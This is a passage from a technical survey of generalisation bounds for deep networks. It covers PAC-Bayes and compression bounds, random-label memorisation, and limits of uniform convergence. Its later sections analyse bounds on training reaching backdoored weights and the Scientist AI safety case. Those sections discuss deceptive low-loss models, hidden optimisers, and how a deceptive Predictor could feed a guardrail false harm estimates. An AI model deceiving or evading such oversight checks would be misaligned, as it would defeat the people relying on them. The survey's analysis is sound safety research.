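| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| *Measured error of the original network* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

Pick-To-Learn uses a related kind of compression, in which a small part of the training set is enough to reproduce the surrogate. A bound based on weight norms is far worse than any of these, at 3.1 × 10⁸ per cent on MNIST and 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent on CIFAR-10.

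The best surrogate in both columns gets its guarantee from an ordinary test, and the compression and PAC-Bayes surrogates nearly do the same. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained these surrogates on at least half of the training data and computed the bound only on the rest. The surrogates with the best bounds barely changed after that first stage. The compressed one's description was about 30 bytes, and the PAC-Bayes one's average divergence was only 1.6.

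Disagreement is also a pessimistic measure. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate's bound was 20.2 per cent, and disagreement added about 15 points. Much of this probably came from images that the original network classified correctly and the surrogate did not, since the original was much more accurate. If the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement had labels, an ordinary test on them would have a margin of about 1.6 points. The method is therefore most useful when labels are expensive but unlabelled inputs are cheap.

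It can also compare two networks that have no useful bounds of their own. For 4-bit versions of the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, used to classify product reviews, the best bounds on the difference in error from the original models were about 2 per cent.

### Sparse features

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) also uses a stand-in, but builds it from the model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The stand-in is the same language model with the rewritten activations in place of the original ones. Its penalty depends on how many sets of features can be chosen from the dictionary, not on the number of weights.

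The test used 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens and measured loss in bits per token. The bound was 14.86 bits for GPT-2 Small, where random guessing gives 15.62, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, where random guessing gives 17.97. These bounds apply to the original models with their predictions mixed equally with uniform guesses. The stand-in models' measured losses were 7.35 and 6.39 bits, so the penalties added to them make up about half of each bound.

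Part of this looseness is avoidable. GPT-2's set of active features contained 24,390 of the 24,576 in the dictionary. Specifying the set by the 186 features it leaves out lowers the main penalty from 6.96 bits to about 1.5. But a set that contains 99 per cent of the dictionary is weak evidence that the model generalises because it uses few features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the held-out losses would give a tighter bound, but they offer theirs as an explanation of generalisation.

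### Bounds on the trained network without a stand-in

Golikov's bound applies to the original network, and calculating its penalty requires neither a trained model nor held-out data. The bound compares the network with a linear network trained in the same way. The linear network's weights depend on only a few numbers that summarise the training data, so the penalty for describing them is small. A second term accounts for the difference between the two networks and grows quickly with training time.

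The method gives an informative bound only if the network is almost linear. Golikov tested two-layer networks on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, using leaky relu units, which multiply negative inputs by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero as ordinary relu does. The bound was informative only if this slope was at least 0.99, and a slope of 1 makes the network linear.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports much stronger results, with non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks of up to 600 million weights. For one large vision transformer, the bound was 0.3 and the validation error was 0.2. Bazinet and colleagues computed the same type of bound for their own networks and got 0.87 on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error of about 0.9.

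Than and Phan divide the possible inputs into regions and add two terms to the training error. A more serious problem with their theorem is that, in the version they compute, these terms depend on how many training examples fall into each region, but not on the network or how it was trained. If a million examples are spread evenly over 100 regions, the two terms can add up to as little as 0.26 at 95 per cent confidence. Any network with no training errors would then have a population error of at most 26 per cent.

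But a program that memorised the training examples and answered every other input wrongly would have no training errors and a population error close to 100 per cent. The theorem allows the network to depend on the training data in any way, so it cannot be correct as stated. The proof outline replaces the trained network with a fixed one and averages over networks afterwards, which does not appear to account for the network having been fitted to those same examples. The figure of 0.3 is not a guarantee unless somebody repairs the proof.

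## Why are most generalisation bounds loose, and can any be tight?

Most generalisation bounds are loose because they use information that does not distinguish networks that generalise well from those that do not. If two networks get the same bound, it has to be high enough for the worse one. Bounds can be tight when they also use facts about the training method or the data, but for large networks no bound is tight for every combination of training method and data.

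### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, first with the real labels and then with every label replaced by a random one. They kept the learning rate and everything else the same. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. The researchers had expected training to fail or slow down, because random labels have no connection to the images.

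| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels, but its accuracy on new images was 0.11 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the share of random labels grew.

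The runs in the table used no explicit regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions). Regularisation helped on real labels, but not by much on CIFAR-10, where weight decay and random cropping together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent. It also did not reliably prevent memorisation. The ImageNet network still fitted 91 per cent of the random labels with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

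Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise any answers to n different inputs of d numbers each. The network first turns each input into a single, distinct number. Each hidden unit has a threshold just below one of these numbers and outputs zero for all the smaller ones, so we can set the output weights one at a time. For example, suppose the inputs become 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the required answers are 1, 0 and 1. An output weight of 2 on the first unit gives the right answer for the first input. A weight of −6 on the second unit then corrects the second answer, and a weight of 10 on the third corrects the third. Memorising CIFAR-10 this way takes about 100,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table.

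### Why the architecture is not enough

Suppose a bound adds to the training error a penalty that depends only on the architecture and n. The bound must hold for every distribution, including one that gives each image a random label. With random labels, Inception has a training error of zero and a population error of 90 per cent, so no proof can bring the penalty below 90 percentage points. Since the penalty doesn't depend on the labels, it is just as large for the real ones, where the test error is only about 14 per cent.

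This argument applies to the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class of networks. Uniform stability has the same weakness, because it must hold for every possible training set, including those with random labels. If the loss is the error rate, a method that fits random labels in ten classes must have a stability constant s of at least about 0.9.

Generalisation bounds can still be useful if their penalties depend on the trained weights. Bartlett and colleagues' normalised margins and Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound were both worse for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on real ones.

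### A classifier that fails on a copy of its training set

Many researchers responded by restricting the class to networks that training returns and looking for a uniform-convergence bound, which limits the difference between training error and population error for every network in the class at once. Such bounds are usually two-sided, meaning they limit the difference in both directions. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that this approach can fail even with the smallest possible class.

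Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. The first part of the input, x₁, reveals the class. The second part, x₂, is random noise in D dimensions, with D much larger than n and a squared length close to 32. The weights start at zero, and one gradient step on each training example makes w₂ the sum of the training set's noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's class.

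For a training example of class +1, the signal contributes 4 to the output. The noise contributes about 32, because w₂ includes this example's own noise vector, and the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. The output is about 36, so the prediction is correct. The noise in a fresh input is unrelated to w₂. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, it typically moves the output by about 1, so the signal determines the prediction. The classifier gets about one fresh input in 26,000 wrong.

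If we reverse the sign of x₂ in every training example but keep x₁ and the class, the noise contributes −32 and the output becomes about −28. The classifier then gets every altered example wrong.

The altered copy is as likely to be drawn as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. With δ = 0.05, a bound fails on each with probability at most 5 per cent, so it must hold on both in at least 90 per cent of draws. The class includes the classifier trained on the original, since training returns it. That classifier has nearly zero population error but 100 per cent error on the altered copy. Any two-sided bound for the class must therefore allow a difference of nearly 100 percentage points between sample error and population error, even if every classifier in the class generalises well.

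Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions, and the two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. They altered the training set by moving each point to the other sphere and switching its label. The network misclassified the whole altered set, even with about 60,000 points, although its test error fell as the training set grew. They observed this misclassification in an experiment but did not prove it for this network. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training examples. New inputs rarely land in these distortions, but a uniform-convergence bound has to allow for them.

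The failure is in the harmless direction, because the classifier does worse on the altered copy than on fresh data, whereas a useful guarantee only has to rule out doing much worse on fresh data than on the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they say existing techniques bound both sides. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* repeats another of their caveats, that uniform convergence may still work when training uses explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

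These results don't contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary in this sense and still fail to explain how a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter began by training five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data, using one example per step. With ten times as many examples, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues rose by a factor of at least 4.8. The bound divides by √n, where n is the number of training examples, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

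In the linear example, the length of w₂ grows like √n because each training example adds another noise vector. A bound that divides the length of the weights by √n therefore does not improve with more data.

### A simpler network nearby

In the linear example, setting w₂ to zero gives a classifier with a small test error and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter note that this doesn't fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still supply part of the explanation. They compare the trained network with a simpler surrogate and split its average generalisation gap into three parts:

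gap of the original = (population error of the original − population error of the surrogate) + (gap of the surrogate) + (training error of the surrogate − training error of the original).

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence. In one of their examples, each input is a string of bits, and the right answer depends on whether more than half its bits are 1. The classifier follows this rule, except that it gives the wrong answer when an input is the exact reverse of a training input and is not itself in the training set. With 100 bits and 60,000 examples, almost no fresh input is the reverse of a training input, but the classifier fails on the set of all reversed training inputs. A uniform-convergence bound for the original classifier is therefore vacuous.

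Their surrogate randomly redraws some bits of every training input each time it makes a prediction. If it redraws 30 bits, a reversed training input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering the exception. The average population error stays the same. Uniform convergence now works for the surrogate, and Negrea and colleagues' formula limits the original's average gap to about 0.08 percentage points.

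A surrogate that forgets all the training data trivially has uniform convergence, but then its own gap equals the gap we wanted to bound, which explains nothing. Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression with more weights than examples, where their surrogate is the same method trained on labels without noise. That works in a proof, but nobody with a real dataset knows which part of each label is noise. Neither example is a deep network, so the method shows that uniform convergence can be useful but not how to apply it to the networks people train.

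### Do the bounds at least rank networks correctly?

A loose bound could still be informative if it were higher for networks that generalise worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this for more than 40 complexity measures, some taken from bounds and others from experiments. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and reported surprising failures as well as some promising measures.

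However, averages over many settings can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tests 24 measures in many separate settings and finds that each one always predicts the wrong direction of change in at least one setting. Most of the measures correctly predict the effect of changing the size of the training set.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile. Changing the learning rate slightly or switching to another version of stochastic gradient descent may barely affect a network's performance but can reverse the trend of a measure such as the path norm as the training set grows. One PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such changes but did not reflect the data's complexity. A different PAC-Bayes bound did reflect it. This bound uses the marginal likelihood, the probability that a network drawn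 from the prior would produce the training labels, so it describes functions instead of one set of trained weights.

Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of how the length of the weight vector can mislead as a measure of generalisation. They fitted a linear model to MNIST and chose the shortest weight vector that matched every training label. The test error was 1.2 per cent and the weight vector had a length of about 220. Applying a wavelet transform to the images beforehand halved the error to 0.6 per cent but increased the length to 390.

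### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues prove that some of this looseness is unavoidable. They call a bound tight if it is close to the population error with high probability, and uniformly tight if this is true for every combination of training algorithm and distribution. (Learning theorists also use "tight" in a weaker sense. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, show that the best stability bounds have nearly the right order of magnitude in the worst case.)

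Their first result concerns bounds that use only the training set, the trained network and the class of networks. Suppose the class can produce every labelling of v inputs, the number of training examples n is at most v/2, and the true labelling is chosen at random. One training program returns a particular network whenever that network fits the training data, and that network happens to label every input correctly. A second program picks at random among all the networks that fit, so its population error averages at least 25 per cent, as in Seldin's example with coin-flip labels.

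Both programs return a network that fits the data, and the program used can't be identified from the network or the data. A bound computed from the network and the data must therefore give the same value in both cases. No value is a better compromise than 12.5 per cent, but that is 12.5 percentage points too high for the first program and, on average, at least 12.5 points too low for the second. A valid upper bound can't be too low, so it has to be loose for the first program.

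This result arguably covers bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, spectral norms, path norms and sharpness, and some compression bounds. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which bounds fit their definition. The theorem doesn't prove that any particular bound is loose for any particular network, so it is compatible with the useful numbers in the previous section. For example, a description-length bound is tight for an accurate network with a short description and loose for an equally accurate network with a long one.

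### What a tight bound has to know

Information about the training algorithm can help make a bound tight. If an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same network, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tight bound on that network's error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for rich enough classes, an algorithm that learns some part of the class well cannot have a bound that is tight for every distribution.

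The main example uses parity functions, which equal 1 when an odd number of the bits in some fixed group are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs have three bits and the training data are 100 with answer 1 and 010 with answer 0. Two parity functions fit these data. One uses only the first bit, and the other uses the first and third. An algorithm that ignores the third bit whenever the data allow it will choose the first function. Its population error is zero if that function is correct and 50 per cent if the other one is. Even someone who knows exactly how the algorithm works can't tell from these data which case applies.

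Gastpar and colleagues extend this to problems with more than two labels. With 11 labels, any estimate of the error has a more than 40% chance of being off by about 45 percentage points or more, so it is not much better than a guess. Parity functions are very different from photographs, but neural networks can represent them, and some specially designed networks can learn some of them by gradient descent.

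One way to avoid the impossibility result is to state which distributions the bound is meant for. In the three-bit example, anyone who knows that the third bit is irrelevant can conclude that the error is zero. Another way is to make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the kind of learning the theorem relies on. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating either the distributions or the assumptions with every new bound for large networks. They accept that others may not care about uniform tightness, since one can often check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained network.

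*Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that uses the geometry of both the training set and the test set. On MNIST, the bound was within 22 per cent of the true test error on average. The impossibility result doesn't apply to this kind of bound, because the test set adds information about the distribution that isn't in the training set.

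### Does deep learning need a new theory of generalisation?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that such a measure has existed for decades. He points to description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds, in which a network counts as simple if it has a short description. The size of its compressed file is an upper limit on that description's length.

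This measure handles the random-label experiment correctly. Reproducing n random labels from ten classes takes about 3.3 bits per label, so a network that has memorised them usually needs a description of at least 3.3n bits. Putting this into the description-length bound gives a penalty of about 107 percentage points for any n, so the bound is vacuous. A network trained on real labels can have a much shorter description.

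Wilson also argues that the behaviour is not special to neural networks. He fits a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and penalises higher powers more heavily. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x and 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰. The polynomial stays close to a straight line when the data lie on one, but it uses the high powers to fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference like this, which favours some solutions without ruling out others.

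*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues from the random-label experiment that neural networks generalise well on natural data although neither their model class nor the part of it they effectively use is simple. Wilson can accept this because his measure applies to individual networks, not to the class.

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example is a harder case for him. PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous for the trained classifier there, but removing w₂ gives a simple classifier with a good bound. The simple classifier is a neighbour of the trained one, which fits the pattern in the previous section, where many of the useful bounds apply only to compressed or noisy copies of the trained network.

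Description length also doesn't explain why training produces compressible networks. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files than small ones do, and says the reason is an open question. A common explanation is that stochastic gradient descent favours simple solutions. He doubts that this preference is essential, because in some experiments full-batch gradient descent and even drawing weights at random until the training loss was low found networks that generalised about as well. He suggests instead that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones do.

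Even if Wilson is right, a preference for simple networks helps only when it suits the data. Gastpar and colleagues' theorem implies that no such preference can give tight bounds for every distribution. Wilson cites evidence that both neural networks and real-world data are biased towards short descriptions, but this is an empirical finding about the data people use, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold for a new dataset.

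Wilson is convincing on the narrower claim that the random-label experiment does not refute PAC-Bayes or description-length bounds. Those bounds can explain why a compressible network generalises, but they don't predict which networks will be compressible on which data, and Wilson doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood. For now, people generally have to train a network and compress it to find out whether its bound is tight.

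## Can one prove that training never enters an unsafe region of weights?

Nobody has proved this for a large network. Bounding every weight within an interval can exclude a region with certainty, but so far only for very small networks or small trained parts of larger ones. The alternative is to bound the probability that the weights are in the region at a given time. The bounds discussed here either describe an idealised form of training or depend on quantities that nobody knows how to calculate.

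### Noisy training as Langevin dynamics

Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, models noisy gradient descent as gradient flow with random noise added to every weight:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + σ dB.

Over a short time Δt, each weight moves against its gradient and by a random amount with standard deviation σ√Δt. Eventually the starting point no longer matters, and the weights follow an equilibrium distribution with density proportional to exp(−2L(w)/σ²). Weights with lower loss are more likely, but the noise keeps the weights moving.

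The unsafe region A might contain all the weights with which a model writes code with a hidden backdoor. Let p_t be the probability that the weights are in A at time t, and p_∞ the probability at equilibrium. Oberman assumes that the curvature of the loss in every direction is at least some μ > 0 (strong convexity) and at most β. The lowest loss is 0, and every point in A has a loss of at least G > 0.

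### Rare at the end, likely on the way

Take a single weight with loss ½w² and σ² = 2, starting at 10. At time t the weight has a normal distribution with mean 10e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t), so at equilibrium it is a standard normal. If the unsafe region is [4, 6], its probability is zero at the start and about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ at equilibrium. But at t = ln 2, or about 0.69, the mean is 5 and the variance is ¾, which puts the weight in the region with probability 0.752. This is about 24,000 times the equilibrium value. (Oberman gives a factor of about 10⁵, because his text rounds the equilibrium probability to 10⁻⁵.)

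The equilibrium probability applies only once a run no longer depends on where it started. A run that starts at 10 has to cross [4, 6] to reach the minimum, however rarely it visits that region afterwards. Oberman calls the temporary rise in the region's probability "transient swelling". The usual convergence theorems do not rule it out, because the overall distance from equilibrium can shrink steadily while the probability of one region rises.

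The probability of entering the region at some time is 1, not 0.752, because the path is continuous and cannot get from 10 to below 4 without passing through [4, 6]. Bounds on p_t apply to each time separately. They suit somebody who will deploy the weights from one time fixed in advance, but they do not show that training never enters the region. Even at equilibrium, a run checked at a million widely spaced times would be in [4, 6] at about 32 of them.

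### The probability at the end of training

The first bound on p_∞ compares volumes. Because the curvature is at most β, the total of exp(−2L(w)/σ²) over all weights is at least (πσ²/β)^(d/2), where d is the number of weights and π is the usual constant. Inside A, the same expression is at most exp(−2G/σ²). For a region of volume V this gives

p_∞ ≤ V exp(−2G/σ²) / (πσ²/β)^(d/2).

Oberman's version also covers regions of infinite volume, if the volume of the part where the loss is below a given level grows no faster than a power of that level. If πσ² exceeds β, the denominator grows exponentially with d, and he concludes that p_∞ is exponentially small in the number of weights.

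This conclusion holds only if the volume of the region does not grow just as fast. Oberman states this condition, but he also claims that the conclusion holds for regions defined by a fixed number of weights, which appears to be wrong. With loss ½‖w‖² and σ² = 2, every weight is an independent standard normal at equilibrium. The region where the first weight exceeds 4 therefore has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ whether the network has one weight or a million. For 100 weights, considering only the denominator would give a factor of about 10⁻⁴⁰.

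The second bound applies when the noise is small and does not depend on volume. Every point of A is at least √(2G/β) from the minimum, while equilibrium weights are mostly within about √(dσ²/2μ) of it. The bound is informative only if the first distance is larger, which requires G to exceed dβσ²/(4μ). Even in the best case, β = μ, this threshold equals the average loss at equilibrium, so the bound is informative only if all unsafe weights have a higher loss than training typically ends with. In the one-weight example, G is 8 and the bound is 1.1 per cent, compared with a true value of 0.003 per cent. With 16 weights and the same G, the bound is vacuous.

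### The bound along the trajectory

For any time t, Oberman proves that

p_t ≤ p_∞ + √(χ² p_∞) e^(−μt).

Here χ² measures how far the starting distribution is from equilibrium. Let r be the density at time t divided by the equilibrium density. Then χ² is the average of (r − 1)² at equilibrium when t = 0. Strong convexity makes this average shrink at least as fast as e^(−2μt) during training. The excess p_t − p_∞ depends only on the values of r − 1 in A, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound.

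Once t exceeds the burn-in time ln(χ²/p_∞)/(2μ), p_t is at most twice p_∞. The burn-in time grows in proportion to d in the worst case, and before it the bound can exceed 1. In the example, starting at exactly 10 makes χ² infinite, so we instead take a start spread around 10 with standard deviation 1. Then χ² is about e¹⁰⁰ and the burn-in time is about 55. The true probability peaks at 0.68 and is below twice its equilibrium value by about t = 4.1, roughly a thirteenth of the burn-in time.

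A second bound has no burn-in time. If the starting density is at most M times the equilibrium density p_∞ everywhere, then p_t ≤ M p_∞ throughout training. For a starting distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation ½, M is 2, and the probability of [4, 6] never exceeds 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. But for 100 weights with this starting distribution, M is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so the bound is useful only for regions whose equilibrium probability is below 10⁻³⁰.

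### What isolation adds

The probability of some regions approaches equilibrium faster than the rate μ. With the quadratic loss, a shift in the mean of the weights decays like e^(−μt), while a change in their spread decays like e^(−2μt). If a region is symmetric around the minimum, a small shift in the mean raises the probability of one side and lowers that of the other, and the two effects cancel. The region's probability therefore approaches equilibrium at the rate 2μ, which halves the burn-in time.

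Oberman defines a local rate for every region and calculates it for three kinds of region. With many weights, the equilibrium distribution concentrates in a thin shell around the minimum, so the weights are rarely in a small ball, even one centred on the minimum. The probability of being in that ball settles at the rate 2μ. For a ball far outside the shell, the probability settles almost as fast for a long time, because only a tiny part of the excess decays slowly. A slice of the shell has no such advantage, because the weights can drift into it along the shell without meeting a barrier.

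A faster rate shortens the burn-in time but doesn't prevent swelling. Adding the mirror image [−6, −4] makes the unsafe region symmetric and cuts the burn-in time from about 55 to 27. The run from 10 still crosses [4, 6], and its probability of being there still reaches 0.68. Only the bound with M guarantees a low peak, and it applies only if the run starts close to equilibrium.

### Where the assumptions fail

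A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, but a network's loss usually has many, because swapping hidden units doesn't change the function the network computes. Oberman suggests reading the theorem as a model of fine-tuning or late training, near one minimum. The bounds along the trajectory also still hold when the loss has some bumps, with a slower rate in place of μ. But for a bump of height 1 with σ² = 0.1, the guaranteed rate falls by a factor of e²⁰, or about 490 million.

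Some networks also have no equilibrium distribution. The network abx correctly outputs 1 at input 1 whenever ab = 1, and the weights that satisfy this extend to infinity. The integral of exp(−2L/σ²) over all weights is therefore infinite, so the function cannot be scaled to a probability distribution. Weight decay would make the integral finite.

Real minibatch noise also differs from the noise in the model, which has the same strength in every direction and at all weights. For example, minibatch noise vanishes at weights that fit every example perfectly, so a real run can stop there, but Langevin dynamics keeps moving. Oberman leaves uneven noise to future work. He extends the set bound to training in discrete steps with added noise, given a separate convergence theorem. The available theorems need η to be at most about 1/β, so they don't cover training at the edge of stability, where the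 sharpness is about 2/η.

The most serious restriction for safety is that unsafe weights must have a higher loss. Backdoors are one of Oberman's examples of what one might want to exclude, but a backdoor that responds to a phrase missing from the training data may not raise the training loss at all. He acknowledges that a deceptive model with low loss violates the assumption by definition and that no argument based on the equilibrium distribution can exclude it. He relies on a guardrail that checks outputs after training to catch such models.

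### The Scientist AI Predictor

That guardrail is part of the Scientist AI, a proposed design that motivated Oberman's work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design's safety case. Oberman is one of the paper's co-authors, several of whom work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded.

The Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. Training aims to bring its answers close to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule. The dataset records most text as "this person claimed X" rather than "X is true". This is meant to let the Predictor explain why people say things without learning to imitate them. Separate code does any planning. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a chosen harm by too much.

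Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail, raise the log-odds of that harm over the whole deployment by more than a set limit. The exact posterior is the judge of this. They then sort Predictors into narrow bands by loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. At every training step,

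P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof is an average over bands. Suppose that 20 per cent of runs are in a high-loss band, where one Predictor in a million was dangerous at initialisation, and the rest are in a low-loss band, where the fraction was one in 100 million. If training raises each fraction at most a hundredfold (C = 100), the total probability is at most about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is below CR = 10⁻⁴. With C = 1,000,000, CR would be 1 and the bound vacuous. As Bengio and colleagues say, the theorem is algebra once one grants that C is limited, so its value depends on the arguments that C and R are small.

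### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R covers only harms that need many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If each misjudgement independently had a 1 per cent chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this calculation as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

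A network's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they all depend on the same weights. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band had learned that flattery never harms anyone, that single false belief could cause most of the 10,000 mistakes, and R would be close to 1 per cent.

An appendix to the paper uses a geometric assumption instead of independence. If a Predictor's errors point in a uniformly random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and 10 of the dimensions matter for the harm, then those 10 contain 1 per cent of the squared error on average. The probability that they contain 10 per cent or more is at most about 4 × 10⁻³². Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie along directions that hardly affect the loss. A shared false belief could produce errors of this kind.

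Bengio argued in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The theorem needs the stronger claim that they are also rare among Predictors with the same low loss. Sampling randomly initialised networks is not a practical way to measure the fraction of low-loss Predictors that are agentic, because such networks will hardly ever have a very low loss.

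### Why training might not favour them

The argument for a small C relies on consequence-invariant training, in which the training objective, the weight updates and the choice of which version to keep may depend on the fixed data, but not on what happens after anyone uses the Predictor's answers. Such training never directly rewards a Predictor for bringing about an outcome.

The formal version is a symmetry requirement. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and published predictions influence the direction. Swapping up and down gives an equally likely world. A Predictor that respects this symmetry cannot push the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would also have to push it towards −5. It can still push the number towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. The requirement applies to training, not to each trained Predictor, so a run could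 produce a Predictor that steers towards 5 as long as one that steers towards −5 is equally likely.

Removing the direct reward doesn't make C small by itself. Bengio and colleagues accept that training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if danger is correlated with something that affects training, such as the size of the gradients. They consider a large effect unlikely. But training can select strongly for a property that the objective doesn't reward. At the edge of stability, for example, ordinary training keeps the sharpness near 2/η. Whether training also selects for dangerous properties is an empirical question.

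### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a capable predictor might learn to make the world easier to predict. They reply that training cannot reward this, because later outcomes never enter the current training run, though they may enter a later dataset as ordinary records. Another objection is that training could by chance produce a hidden optimiser with its own goals. They answer that such an optimiser would still have to make coordinated errors to cause harm, so R and C already account for it. This is true by definition, but it gives no independent reason to think that R and C are small.

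A prediction can also change what it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. The design treats each published answer as an action whose effects the Predictor must forecast, and the surrounding code chooses between self-consistent answers by explicit rules. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post critical of the programme, questions the idea of an AI that predicts the world but cannot model itself. The 2026 design seems to meet part of that criticism by having the Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers. The post also argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

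A model's answers may not reveal what it has learned internally, and this is the objection that Bengio and colleagues leave most open. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that it may be easier to get models to pursue prediction than other training goals, because prediction is a simple objective. But it repeats an earlier warning that a model trained to predict camera images reports only what the cameras will show, even if somebody has tampered with them. The Scientist AI should reduce this problem by explaining its answers in ordinary language and giving each statement a probability. This check could still miss information that the network cannot put into words.

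The guardrail has a related weakness because it uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm. A deceptive Predictor with low loss could also give it false estimates. Leaving such models to the guardrail, as Oberman does, therefore returns the problem to R and C. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, which need not share the Predictor's errors.

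### What is proved and what the design must provide

Bengio and colleagues prove that the product bound follows from the assumed limit on C and that the exact posterior satisfies the symmetry requirement. They also prove the more detailed bound in the appendix, given its assumptions about geometry and training. They do not prove that R is small for any specific harm, that C is small for any training method, or that a real network would come close enough to the posterior to be useful. They list requirements for labelling the training text but do not give a finished algorithm.

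Another assumption is that the exact posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. Readers who doubt the limit on C can use a simpler result, that the Predictor becomes as safe as the posterior as computation grows without bound. That result does not apply to the Predictor at any finite stage of training.

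LawZero describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim about R by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, because the search could have missed them.

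## Are the proofs correct, and do they hold for the program that runs?

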